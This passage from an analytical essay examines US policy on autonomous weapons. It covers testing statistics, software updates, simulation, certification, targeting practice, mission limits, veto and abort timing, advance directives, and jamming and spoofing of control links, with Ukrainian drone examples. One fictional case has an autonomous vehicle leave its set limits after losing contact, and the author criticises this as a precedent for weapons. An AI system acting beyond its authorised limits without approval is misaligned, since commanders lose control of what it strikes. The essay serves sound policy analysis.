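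The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack either. A Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the text, since the senior review exists to approve weapons that can attack without a further human decision. Emil Michael, the under secretary who must approve these weapons before development, was closer to the text in November 2026 when he called for "appropriate human judgment at every level", in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*.

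The deputy secretary of defense can still waive the senior review by three officials for an undefined "urgent military need". The 2023 edition no longer expressly exempts the legal review from this waiver. But a separate provision requires a legal review whenever a service acquires or modifies such a weapon, and the waiver mentions neither that provision nor the general duty to test. On paper, then, an urgently needed weapon must still go through testing and legal review.

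Outsiders can't tell how strict the process is in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. The services could have built only exempt weapons, or they could have interpreted the exemptions generously. A Pentagon spokesperson later declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A refusal to approve a weapon would be the best evidence that officials take the review seriously, but the public has no way to learn of one.

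On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, so a newer edition may replace parts of the 2023 text.

### How many tests are enough

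The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" without giving a number. Suppose a buyer sets the limit at one attack per 1,000 civilian vehicles the weapon examines. In each trial, testers show the weapon one civilian vehicle, and the weapon fails if it attacks the vehicle.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A weapon that fails exactly once in 1,000 times would get through 100 trials without a failure about 90% of the time, so 100 good results say very little. To exclude a failure rate above *p* at 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a weapon with that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

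(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The testers therefore need roughly 3/*p* trials.

| Failure rate to exclude | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 29 |
| More than 1 in 100 | 299 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

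If one trial fails, testers need about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. A weapon ten times better than required, with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that a Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $1 million. At that price, 2,995 live firings would cost about $3 billion. Testers can avoid most of the expense by flying a weapon's sensor past vehicles on an aircraft and recording what the software would have attacked. They still have to find the vehicles and arrange them in enough different ways.

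This last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the bound holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose the weapon passes 2,995 trials in dry summer weather. In the war, a tenth of its encounters with civilian vehicles take place in snow, where it wrongly attacks 5% of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit, even though the testers calculated the bound correctly.

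Testers could include snow in its proper proportion, in about 300 of 3,000 trials. If all 3,000 succeed, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 for that mix of weather. But the 300 snow trials rule out only a failure rate above one in 100 in snow, so a commander fighting a winter campaign has a guarantee ten times weaker than the one on the certificate. Getting the full guarantee for every combination of snow or no snow, day or night, fog or clear air, and town or country would take 16 sets of 2,995 trials, or 47,920 in total.

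Repeating a trial doesn't necessarily add information either. If testers film ten buses 300 times each, they learn mainly about those ten buses. Because the trials aren't independent, the formula overstates what they prove.

Random trials measure a weapon's average performance, but an enemy will look for the conditions it handles worst and recreate them. For example, one pattern of netting might make the software classify any lorry as a rocket launcher. If no trial includes that pattern, the weapon passes, and an enemy who discovers the flaw can drape the netting over civilian lorries to draw its fire. The team playing the enemy in an operational test should therefore be free to search for such weaknesses. If the team finds none in a month, that is useful evidence, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

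### After a software update

The 2,995 trials are direct evidence only about the version of the software that the testers used. After an update, engineers have to argue that the old results still apply. That argument can be good if they changed an isolated piece of code, such as the timer, but it is much weaker if they retrained the software that recognises targets, because training on new pictures can alter its response to old ones. For example, training it to recognise a repainted launcher may make it worse at recognising ambulances.

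The Department of Defense requires new testing after changes to a system, to check that the changes have not degraded critical safety features. Its directive calls for automated tools where feasible and allows for further tests of each new or altered operating state. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need operational testing again.

A weapon needs a new senior review only if changes in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures are large enough to take it outside its earlier approval. The directive has no numerical test for this. When a service asks, a working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review. The service that wants an update is therefore largely the one that first judges how important the update is.

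Officials want software that engineers can correct within days, and the directive makes fast reprogramming a condition of fielding. But no test range can stage thousands of new encounters every week. Requiring complete retesting after each update would leave troops with software that the enemy has already learned to fool, while a light check would let new errors through. Separating the target-recognition software from the code for time limits, boundaries and the abort command would help, because engineers could then update target recognition often without changing that code.

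The people who check updates also need to know how engineers produced them. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires teams to record which models and significant datasets they used. These records make errors easier to trace, but reviewers won't find a fault by reading the code if it exists only in what the software learned from its training images.

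### What a simulation can show

Simulation allows many more trials, since a computer can run a million encounters overnight. If none of them ends in a wrongful attack, the same formula excludes a failure rate above about three in a million, but only for the simulator. The simulator contains only the kinds of snow, netting and civilian behaviour that its builders thought of, and software may respond differently to a simulated lorry than to a real, dirty one behind a hedge.

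Supporters and sceptics of simulation both have good evidence. Cummings used images from a 3D simulator to show how a recognition program failed when a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine appeared in unusual poses. A bus on its side is rare on a road but fairly common in a battle, and testers can easily turn one over in a simulator. Yet she also argued in 2019 that engineers didn't know how to predict such mistakes or test for them adequately. Recognition software has improved since, but testers can still overlook situations in which it might fail.

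Simulation is therefore more convincing when it reveals a failure than when it reveals none. Engineers can check on a test range whether a simulated failure really happens. They can also stage a few hundred of the simulated encounters in the field and compare the results. If the field and simulated results agree closely, the simulator deserves more trust for similar encounters. The president's June memorandum called for standardised methods of testing AI within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range, subject to funding. Such a range would be particularly useful for these comparisons.

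### Buying quickly

Procurement officers also affect what testers can check, because they write the contract. If the contract doesn't give the government access to the training images, testers can't tell whether their "new" test images resemble ones the software has already seen. If the supplier can change the software remotely, the version in the field may not be the one that passed testing. To prevent this, the June memorandum requires contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

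Other American changes in 2026 were mainly about speed. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons are probably exempt from senior review because they are supervised defences, so they go through only the ordinary checks. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and officials should issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. The department issued a "corrected copy" of the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

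The memo reasonably treats delay itself as a risk, because a drone can kill people at an undefended base while a gun that might protect them is awaiting approval. Ten days may also be plenty of time for a legal review if the lawyer receives a full set of test results.

The rules on reusing old approvals are more worrying. Once a service has reviewed a weapon's safety for a particular set-up and purpose, it may repeat the review only after a material change that introduces a new risk, according to the department's release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Passing tests at a desert base is little evidence that a gun is safe at a base beside a commercial airport. Officials should count the airport as a material change, because the safety of the rule depends on their doing so.

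Testing could also become less independent. On 30 September Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare and includes a new acquisition process built around rapid testing and fielding. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own budget and operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers working beside users would learn sooner what goes wrong in the field, but their commander would be the person who most wanted the weapon to pass.

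### Certification instead of control

Cummings argued that "meaningful human control" is ill-defined and often illusory, because people make many mistakes under time pressure. She proposed replacing it with "meaningful human certification", which centres on approval before use and has two layers. At the strategic layer, a person certifies that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. At the design layer, the makers and the armed forces prove that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than a human would in similar circumstances.

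By her account, the Tomahawk already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. For moving or unexpected targets, a weapon would have to prove significantly better than people at identifying them, responding to events and respecting the rules of engagement. She thought systems relying on machine learning fell well short of this. She believed that if one ever succeeded, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

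She also wanted international standards, proof of protection against hacking, and an end to the indemnity she said American arms makers have for battlefield accidents. These proposals would put responsibility on people who have time to think and money for testing, unlike a pilot with four seconds to decide.

She admitted that nobody yet knows how to do the certifying. Comparing a weapon with people requires a human error rate measured in the same conditions, and a weapon can make fewer errors overall but more errors with one kind of object. If operators wrongly attack ten in 1,000 civilian vehicles and a weapon only two, the weapon looks five times safer, but both of the vehicles it wrongly attacks might be ambulances. A certificate would need separate error rates for the objects that matter most, each based on a few thousand trials.

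The other objection, which follows from Defina's point about judging particular attacks, is that a certificate covers only a type of weapon and a range of conditions. This objection is weaker against Cummings's proposal than it seems, because people at her strategic layer do judge the particular target. Analysts and lawyers may study a bridge for weeks before a senior official approves a strike on it. They can still be wrong, as in her example of a bomb that hit an embassy because of faulty maps, but they have considered the particular attack as well as the missile.

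The objection is much stronger for a weapon that searches for its targets. Nobody at the strategic layer has studied the particular lorry it will find, so they can certify only a category of target and an area. The certificate might establish that the weapon rarely mistakes a bus for a launcher on certain kinds of road, but not that no family will be sheltering beside the launcher when the weapon strikes. The 2023 directive requires commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval, so before each mission somebody has to compare the roads in the mission area with those in the test report.

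## Limits set for a mission and supervision while it runs

A commander's planning staff normally makes that comparison, and most other important decisions about an attack, before anyone launches a weapon. This is also true of attacks by crewed aircraft, so a bomber pilot may have little left to decide on reaching the target.

### What an F-16 pilot decides

Merel Ekelhof, who researches how armed forces choose targets, describes a typical air strike in *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, through heavy rain and thick cloud. The bombs are JDAMs, which use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

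Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package. It describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the aim point, the weather forecast, the recommended number and type of bombs, and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Intelligence officers, legal advisers and a commander have examined and approved the target. They consider the risk to civilians low if the pilot takes the precautions they prescribed.

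In the air, the pilot follows a cycle that armed forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the compound, the pilot flies to within range of coordinates already in the computer. Fixing a target means confirming that it is the right one, but this pilot can't see through the cloud and has to rely on the staff's work and the aircraft's systems. Tracking is trivial because the compound doesn't move.

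Staff on the ground have already done the work of the "target" phase, which is to weigh the law, the danger to civilians and the risk to friendly forces. Because they found little danger to civilians, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking again. To engage, the pilot presses a switch when the computer indicates the best moment, and the bombs steer themselves. Afterwards the pilot can often report only that the bombs hit, so other people have to find out what they destroyed. The pilot collects no intelligence on the compound and does no legal analysis during the flight.

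In military targeting, many people make the critical decisions at different times, which Ekelhof called "distributed control". Her *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) therefore puts targeting practice at the centre of any analysis of human control. She thought it more useful to ask how the military organisation controls its decisions than whether the pilot controls the bomb.

Her example suits that conclusion particularly well because the target is fixed and the staff had time to study it, which makes the strike a case of "deliberate" targeting. In "dynamic" targeting, crews attack targets that nobody expected or that were not located in time to plan for. A pilot on such a mission might know only which area to patrol until a short message arrives with a target. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) pointed out in *Out of the Loop* that the pilot or a commander on the ground then often weighs the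 likely harm to civilians against the military advantage. The person at the end of the chain therefore matters most when nobody earlier has studied the target.

### Replacing the aircraft

Suppose the air force replaces the F-16 with an uncrewed aircraft that flies to the same coordinates and drops the same bombs automatically. Hardly any decisions change. Whoever launches the aircraft, rather than the pilot, decides to release the bombs, and does so an hour earlier. The system probably wouldn't count as autonomous under the UN characterisation, because people chose the compound.

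If the air force instead sends a weapon to search 25 square kilometres for mobile rocket launchers for two hours, far more will change during the search.

| Decision | F-16 strike on the compound | Weapon searching for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| What to attack | A commander approves one compound | A commander approves a category, and the software picks the object |
| Whether it is the right object | Intelligence staff check before take-off | The software checks in flight, against a profile that engineers wrote |
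| How much harm to expect | Staff estimate it for known buildings | Staff estimate it for a whole area, without knowing where the weapon will strike |
| When to strike | The pilot, at the computer's suggestion | The software, within a period that the commander set |
| Whether to call it off | The pilot, or headquarters by radio | A supervisor if there is a link, otherwise rules that people set before launch |

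Removing the pilot accounts for only a small part of this loss. More is lost because staff no longer study a particular place before the attack, and Cummings's certificate for a weapon that searches for its targets would not include such a study either.

Schmitt and Thurnher, two military lawyers who opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, thought that software could make some of the judgments that no person makes while the weapon is in flight. A computer can follow the procedure armed forces already use to estimate civilian harm, which considers the precision and blast of the weapon, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside. Military advantage is much harder for a computer to judge because it depends on the situation. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops, for example, is worth more than destroying the same tank far from the front.

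Schmitt and Thurnher therefore proposed that people set a ceiling on civilian harm for each kind of target. In intense fighting, they considered a ceiling of one civilian per enemy tank generally reasonable. A commander could adjust the ceiling before launch, or remotely while the weapon searched for targets, and would not use the weapon if its ceiling was too high for the situation and could not be changed. But a ceiling works only if the weapon can detect civilians. If its sensor doesn't detect a family inside a house, the software will count no civilians there and the weapon will attack.

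Other analysts also see staff work as the main means of control. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that states could lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they followed targeting steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use them in the conditions at the time. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, studied recent battlefield experience and found that controlling only the trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended combining safeguards in targeting, policy and testing.

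Both recommendations assume that staff examine the targets, but software now does part of that work. According to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), Israel stores thousands of targets before a conflict in AI-enabled databases that track and update them, and the United States uses the Maven Smart System to manage and even automate its targeting workflow. If an officer approves fifty entries from such a database in an hour, the pilot may be relying on about a minute of human judgement per target.

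### Four limits and what they achieve

A commander who sends out a weapon that searches for targets can limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Engineers decide which of these limits can be set, and the commander sets them for each mission. Puscas's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes a similar list from the chair of the UN talks, who wanted such constraints "applied in individual attacks".

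How well the limits fit the place matters more than their specific values. A commander can remove lorries from the target list and leave only launchers, draw the boundary around a forest so that it excludes the motorway, and start the search after the evening traffic has gone. Allowing one attack and then requiring a report gives people a chance to find out whether it was a mistake.

A rough estimate shows how the limits work together:

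expected wrongful attacks = *d* × *A* × *T* × *q*

Here *d* is the number of protected objects resembling the target that enter each square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area in square kilometres, *T* is the duration in hours, and *q* is the chance that the weapon attacks such an object. The formula and figures are only illustrative. If *d* is 0.02, *A* is 25 and *T* is 2, one such object is expected to enter the area during the mission. If *q* is 0.05, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.05 per mission, or an average of one every 20 missions. Halving both the area and the duration reduces this to 0.0125, or one every 80 missions.

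The estimate counts only objects that enter after the search begins. If the area also contains 0.04 lookalikes per square kilometre at the start, that adds one lookalike to the full mission and brings the expected number of wrongful attacks to 0.1. Halving the area halves the number of objects already there, but halving the duration doesn't change that number, provided the weapon still has time to search everywhere. Halving both lowers the expected number of wrongful attacks to 0.0375, a proportionally smaller reduction than the simple formula suggests.

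The formula also assumes that the weapon classifies each object only once. If it circles and classifies the same bus four times, with independent errors, the chance that it attacks the bus rises from 5% to about 19%. The errors may not be independent, though, because whatever made the bus look like a launcher the first time will probably still be there on the next pass.

Traffic can change even more abruptly. If fighting closes a main road and ten times as many vehicles cross the search area, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.05 to 0.5, even though the weapon hasn't changed. A refugee convoy poses a different problem because the software may make the same mistake about ten similar buses. An average of 0.05 could then mean a small chance of ten wrongful attacks. The average doesn't show that a limit of one attack is particularly valuable in that case.

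Tighter limits also reduce the number of targets a mission can hit. If launchers are spread as evenly as buses across the area and the two hours, halving both the area and the time will spare about three quarters of the buses but miss about three quarters of the launchers. A commander does better by using intelligence to cut the hours and places in which buses are common and launchers are rare. That requires knowing both the area and the weapon. Trabucco wrote in her Just Security essay that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform, and that they need information during planning about how it fails in specific conditions.

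### Approval, veto and abort

During a mission, an operator may have to approve each attack (a human in the loop) or may only be able to veto attacks (a human on the loop). An abort stops an attack or mission that has already begun.

If the operator does nothing, perhaps because the operator is confused, busy or dead, a weapon under a veto rule attacks the target, while one under an approval rule does not. The drone in Trabucco's hypothetical case fired while its operator was still thinking, so it effectively operated under a veto rule even though its display asked for authorisation.

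Operators also need enough time to use a veto. Patriot air-defence crews had ten seconds to reject the computer's solution when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, as Puscas notes. An order to abort must also arrive early enough, because a missile a few seconds from impact may no longer be able to turn away. If the operator needs eight seconds to recognise a mistake, the order takes one second to arrive and the weapon needs three to steer clear, the mistake must be visible to the operator at least twelve seconds before impact. If an enemy interferes with the signal, even twelve seconds may not be enough.

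The number of weapons matters as much as the time for each decision. Suppose one person supervises 12 weapons, each weapon proposes four attacks an hour, and the person needs 90 seconds to consider a proposal. Each hour's 48 proposals would then take 72 minutes to consider. Some targets will get away if the weapons must wait for approval, while weapons that attack unless the person vetoes will attack some targets that nobody has considered.

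### Why ships give permission in advance

Some attacks leave no time for approval. A ship that detects a missile 20 kilometres away has about 67 seconds before it arrives if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and about 24 seconds if it flies at 850 metres per second.

| Distance from the ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
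| 20 km | 67 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 10 km | 33 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 2 km | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

The crew can't use all of this time to think. Suppose the radar and computer need five seconds to establish what the faster object is doing, and an officer needs ten to check the display and approve an attack. By then the missile is a little over seven kilometres away, and the crew has less than nine seconds left to hit it. If a second missile arrives at the same time and the officer needs another ten seconds to approve an attack on that one, it will hit before the officer approves.

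Phalanx, the ship's gun, has even less time because it works only at close range. If it can hit a missile only in the last two kilometres, it has between two and seven seconds. The crew therefore gives permission to fire in advance by switching on the automatic mode. Schmitt and Thurnher note that the gun's threat profile can include altitude as well as speed. A profile that admitted only objects flying faster than 200 metres per second and lower than 300 metres would exclude an airliner at cruising height because of its altitude and a low-flying helicopter because of its speed.

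Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radars and computers to its longer-range weapons, can give people more time. Schmitt and Thurnher list Aegis and Patriot as autonomous weapons that US forces have long operated under human supervision against short-notice missile attacks. If an Aegis ship detects the same fast missile at 100 kilometres, its crew has almost two minutes. That is enough time for a useful veto when there is a single doubtful contact, but it may not be enough when there are twenty.

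Like the limits on a searching weapon, the captain's permission for Phalanx specifies a type of object, an area (within range of the ship) and a period (while the automatic mode is on). It is easier to justify because the gun can measure the most important facts, which are whether an object is fast, low and coming closer. The captain can also withdraw permission when the ship approaches a harbour or friendly aircraft take off.

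Slower targets leave time for human approval, though. A cheap drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 400 seconds to cover the same 20 kilometres. A crew could reasonably let the gun fire automatically at fast missiles and still require approval for slow drones, at least until so many arrive together that it can't consider each one.

### What a supervisor needs to see

An abort button is useful only if the operator can tell when to press it. Puscas says an interface should let the operator observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and direct it. For the weapon searching for launchers, observing means seeing where it is, how much time it has left, and whether it is searching, tracking something or already attacking. Predicting means knowing what it will do next and when an abort will no longer work. Directing means being able to send a command that changes its behaviour and get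 confirmation that the weapon has received it.

The operator also has to understand the surroundings. Puscas uses the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's three levels of "situation awareness": perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator might perceive a large vehicle on a road, understand that it is a bus, and predict that it will pass the launcher just as the weapon strikes. The operator could do none of this with a picture of the launcher alone. An old picture can also mislead, since a bus moving at 15 metres per second travels 300 metres in 20 seconds.

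Simplifying the display doesn't necessarily help. Puscas reports that many engineers who study human performance think a simple screen merely hides the complexity, though militaries often ask for interfaces that operators can readily understand. The operator of a searching weapon needs to know, for instance, that the software has matched only the outline of a launcher, or that fog has created conditions the test report doesn't cover. Designers can have the system warn the operator and request a decision. But trained software can assign high confidence to a wrong identification, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the identification is right.

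Even a very good display helps only if the operator is paying attention to it. People cannot watch a screen for hours while little happens and remain ready to intervene within seconds. A more reliable system makes this worse because its operators have less reason to check it. Proposed remedies include asking operators to search for particular objects or investigate anomalies, and sending messages that prompt them to check the system's status. Endsley, whom Puscas interviewed, thought that operators need meaningful tasks. Busywork would keep them awake but would not necessarily make them think about the target.

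Training matters for the same reason. An army psychologist with experience of such systems concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Crews also need retraining after a software update, or they will expect the weapon to fail where the old version did.

The best evidence in Puscas's study for giving operators less physical control comes from reconnaissance drones. Operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it at whatever mattered while the computer handled the aircraft. Designers therefore removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw from the interface. The operators gave up control they didn't need for the mission and could pay more attention to what the camera showed. The same reasoning would support automating a weapon's flight while a person judges the target, but it doesn't show that the person can leave that judgment to software as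 well.

### Orders written in advance

When people have neither the time nor the communications link to supervise a weapon, they can try to make the difficult decisions beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposed that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous weapon. The idea is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide.

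The directive is meant for operations too fast for people to follow, or so slow that people stop paying attention, such as months of undersea surveillance. It could also cover swarms, where too many things happen at once. Commanders would prepare with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would use simulations that speed up the slow operations and slow down the fast ones, so a commander might spend an afternoon on choices that a weapon will later make in three seconds.

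The document would describe the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions and parameters the commander authorises, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state who is responsible for which functions and what records the weapon must keep. Commanders would have to consider what the weapon should not do, and even whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat. Devitt argued that if the staff gave the commander only part of the relevant information, the commander could not properly be responsible for the result, just as an ill-informed patient hasn't really consented.

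The best argument against the idea also comes from the medical comparison. Devitt conceded that much evidence shows advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in enough depth. She replied that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions and won't change their minds. That reply is good for a smart torpedo with one kind of target in open water. But directives fail largely because circumstances change, and a machine that keeps to its instructions can make that problem worse. Devitt cited the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

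A directive would be more useful if it required the weapon to stop when events suggest that the directive's assumptions are wrong. In the earlier example, the staff expected one lookalike to enter the area in two hours. If that estimate is right and arrivals are random, four or more will enter in only about 2% of two-hour periods. The directive could therefore require the weapon to stop attacking once it has counted four new objects that even partly resemble its target. This rule would stop the attacks in the case of the diverted traffic and perhaps the refugee convoy, but it would not protect a family sheltering beside the first launcher.

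In *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues took up Devitt's phrase but based it on "mission command", in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a mission and let subordinates choose how to carry it out. They would give machines a similar freedom, while people would remain accountable through the chain of command. They argued that if human control means constant supervision, it depends on links that an enemy can disrupt and gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

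Their worked example is a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to send a notification and a recommendation if a route change adds more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to detect, it slows down, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but has no signal, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through and approves.

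Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, because the soldier might die while the vehicle waits for a signal. It would be a much worse precedent for a weapon. Suppose the weapon searching for launchers reaches its boundary without finding one, loses contact and extends the search by 7% because its commander clearly wanted a launcher destroyed. The extra ground may contain a village that the commander deliberately excluded. An order to an autonomous weapon must also specify, before launch, what to do if the notification doesn't get through, which the fictional order did not. In most cases the weapon should not attack outside its limits unless it receives an answer.

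Human subordinates may notice that an order's purpose has lapsed and sensibly depart from it. A patrol waiting in ambush might hear of a ceasefire on the radio, or see enemy soldiers walking about unarmed, and hold its fire. A weapon that has lost contact and recognises only launchers will keep looking for them. Before launch, its commander can at least set its permission to attack to expire early. If a ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch, a weapon with a two-hour permit could still attack for an hour and fifty minutes, while one with a twenty-minute permit could attack for only ten more minutes. The shorter permit will sometimes expire just before a real launcher appears, and the commander must then decide whether to send another weapon.

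## Hacking and jamming of the link between operator and weapon

A commander who can still communicate with a weapon after launch can intervene before its permission to attack expires. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells a case from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it from the aircraft using images from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

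No one had caught the mistake during planning, and the crew had a chance to correct it only because of the control link. But an enemy can try to hack or jam any link that carries an operator's commands, and this risk is the basis of the security argument for removing it.

### Jamming, spoofing and takeover

Jamming blocks a signal, spoofing feeds in a false one, and takeover gives an outsider command of the weapon. If the Serbs had jammed the F-15E's link in those last twelve seconds, the crew couldn't have seen the church or steered the weapon away from it. Jamming prevents the operator from changing the outcome, but it doesn't let an enemy choose what the weapon hits.

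If an enemy uses false signals (spoofing) to make a weapon miscalculate its position by two kilometres, the boundary that a commander drew around a forest also shifts by two kilometres and may enclose a village. The operator's display may still look normal. An enemy who takes control of the weapon can waste it, crash it or send it against a new target.

Removing the control link prevents only the attacks that come through it. Many weapons without a link still navigate by satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or spoof, and then nobody can correct the weapon's course.

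Autonomy also makes a successful takeover more useful to the enemy, as Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out. A hacker might ground a modern fighter but could hardly fly it with a pilot in the cockpit. To use a stolen remotely piloted drone, the hacker would have to reproduce its controls. With a highly autonomous weapon, the hacker would only have to change the high-level instructions, and the weapon would carry them out itself.

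### Confirmed and claimed cases

Compromises of military drones have been publicly confirmed, but the best-known ones were not takeovers. In 2009, US officials acknowledged that insurgents in Iraq had obtained live video from American drones, but there was no evidence that the insurgents had steered any. In 2011, the US Air Force confirmed that it had found malicious software on ground systems that supported its drone crews, but said the crews had kept control of their aircraft throughout.

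Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011 is the most famous disputed case. Both governments agree that the United States lost the aircraft and that Iran recovered it. Iran displayed it, largely intact, and later showed what it said was a copy. Iranian officials claimed that their forces had taken control of the drone electronically and brought it down, while American officials said they had no indication of hostile action and pointed to a malfunction. Neither side has published evidence that would settle whether Iran took control of the drone.

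Scharre notes that in 2015 two researchers showed they could remotely control the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. The manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Military links usually have much better protection than those cars had, so the case shows that remote takeover is possible, but not how likely it is for a weapon.

### How jamming encouraged autonomy in Ukraine

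Jamming is far better documented than hacking. Both armies in Ukraine use large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that usually carry explosives and that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. *Ukraine Rolls Out Dozens of AI Systems* (Hunder, 2024) reports that by October 2024, jamming had made manually piloted drones less effective, and Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made AI systems to get drones to their targets without a pilot.

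The usual remedy is to automate the last stage of flight. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks that part of the picture and steers the drone to the target, so the attack continues even if the link fails.

The most widely quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who works at CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Her March 2025 study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. That would cut the average number of drones needed for each success from between five and ten to fewer than two, which fits Bondar's finding that one or two drones can often do what previously took eight or nine.

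She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems. The percentages are therefore informed estimates rather than results from a controlled trial. Landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target counted as success. A drone that reliably reaches whatever the pilot marked will also hit an ambulance marked by mistake.

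The software typically takes over for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 100 kilometres per hour, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds. Since a person has chosen the particular target, these drones are not autonomous weapons. But if the enemy is jamming the link, nobody can call off the attack in those seconds, even if a child walks up to the vehicle.

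The number of such drones is harder to establish. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, which would have been about a million. That estimate describes Ukraine's goal, not actual deliveries. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian production at 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, so even a million would have been less than a quarter of that output.

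Over the following year, reports began to describe weapons that do more than finish a pilot's attack. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described limited machine-learning functions, such as terminal guidance, as steps towards fully AI-powered drones. By May 2026, according to Nick Brown, a weapons analyst at the defence publisher Janes, Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them (quoted in Teslova, 2026). His description makes the Hornet sound more like a Harpy than an FPV drone with terminal guidance, although it leaves open whether a person approves each strike.

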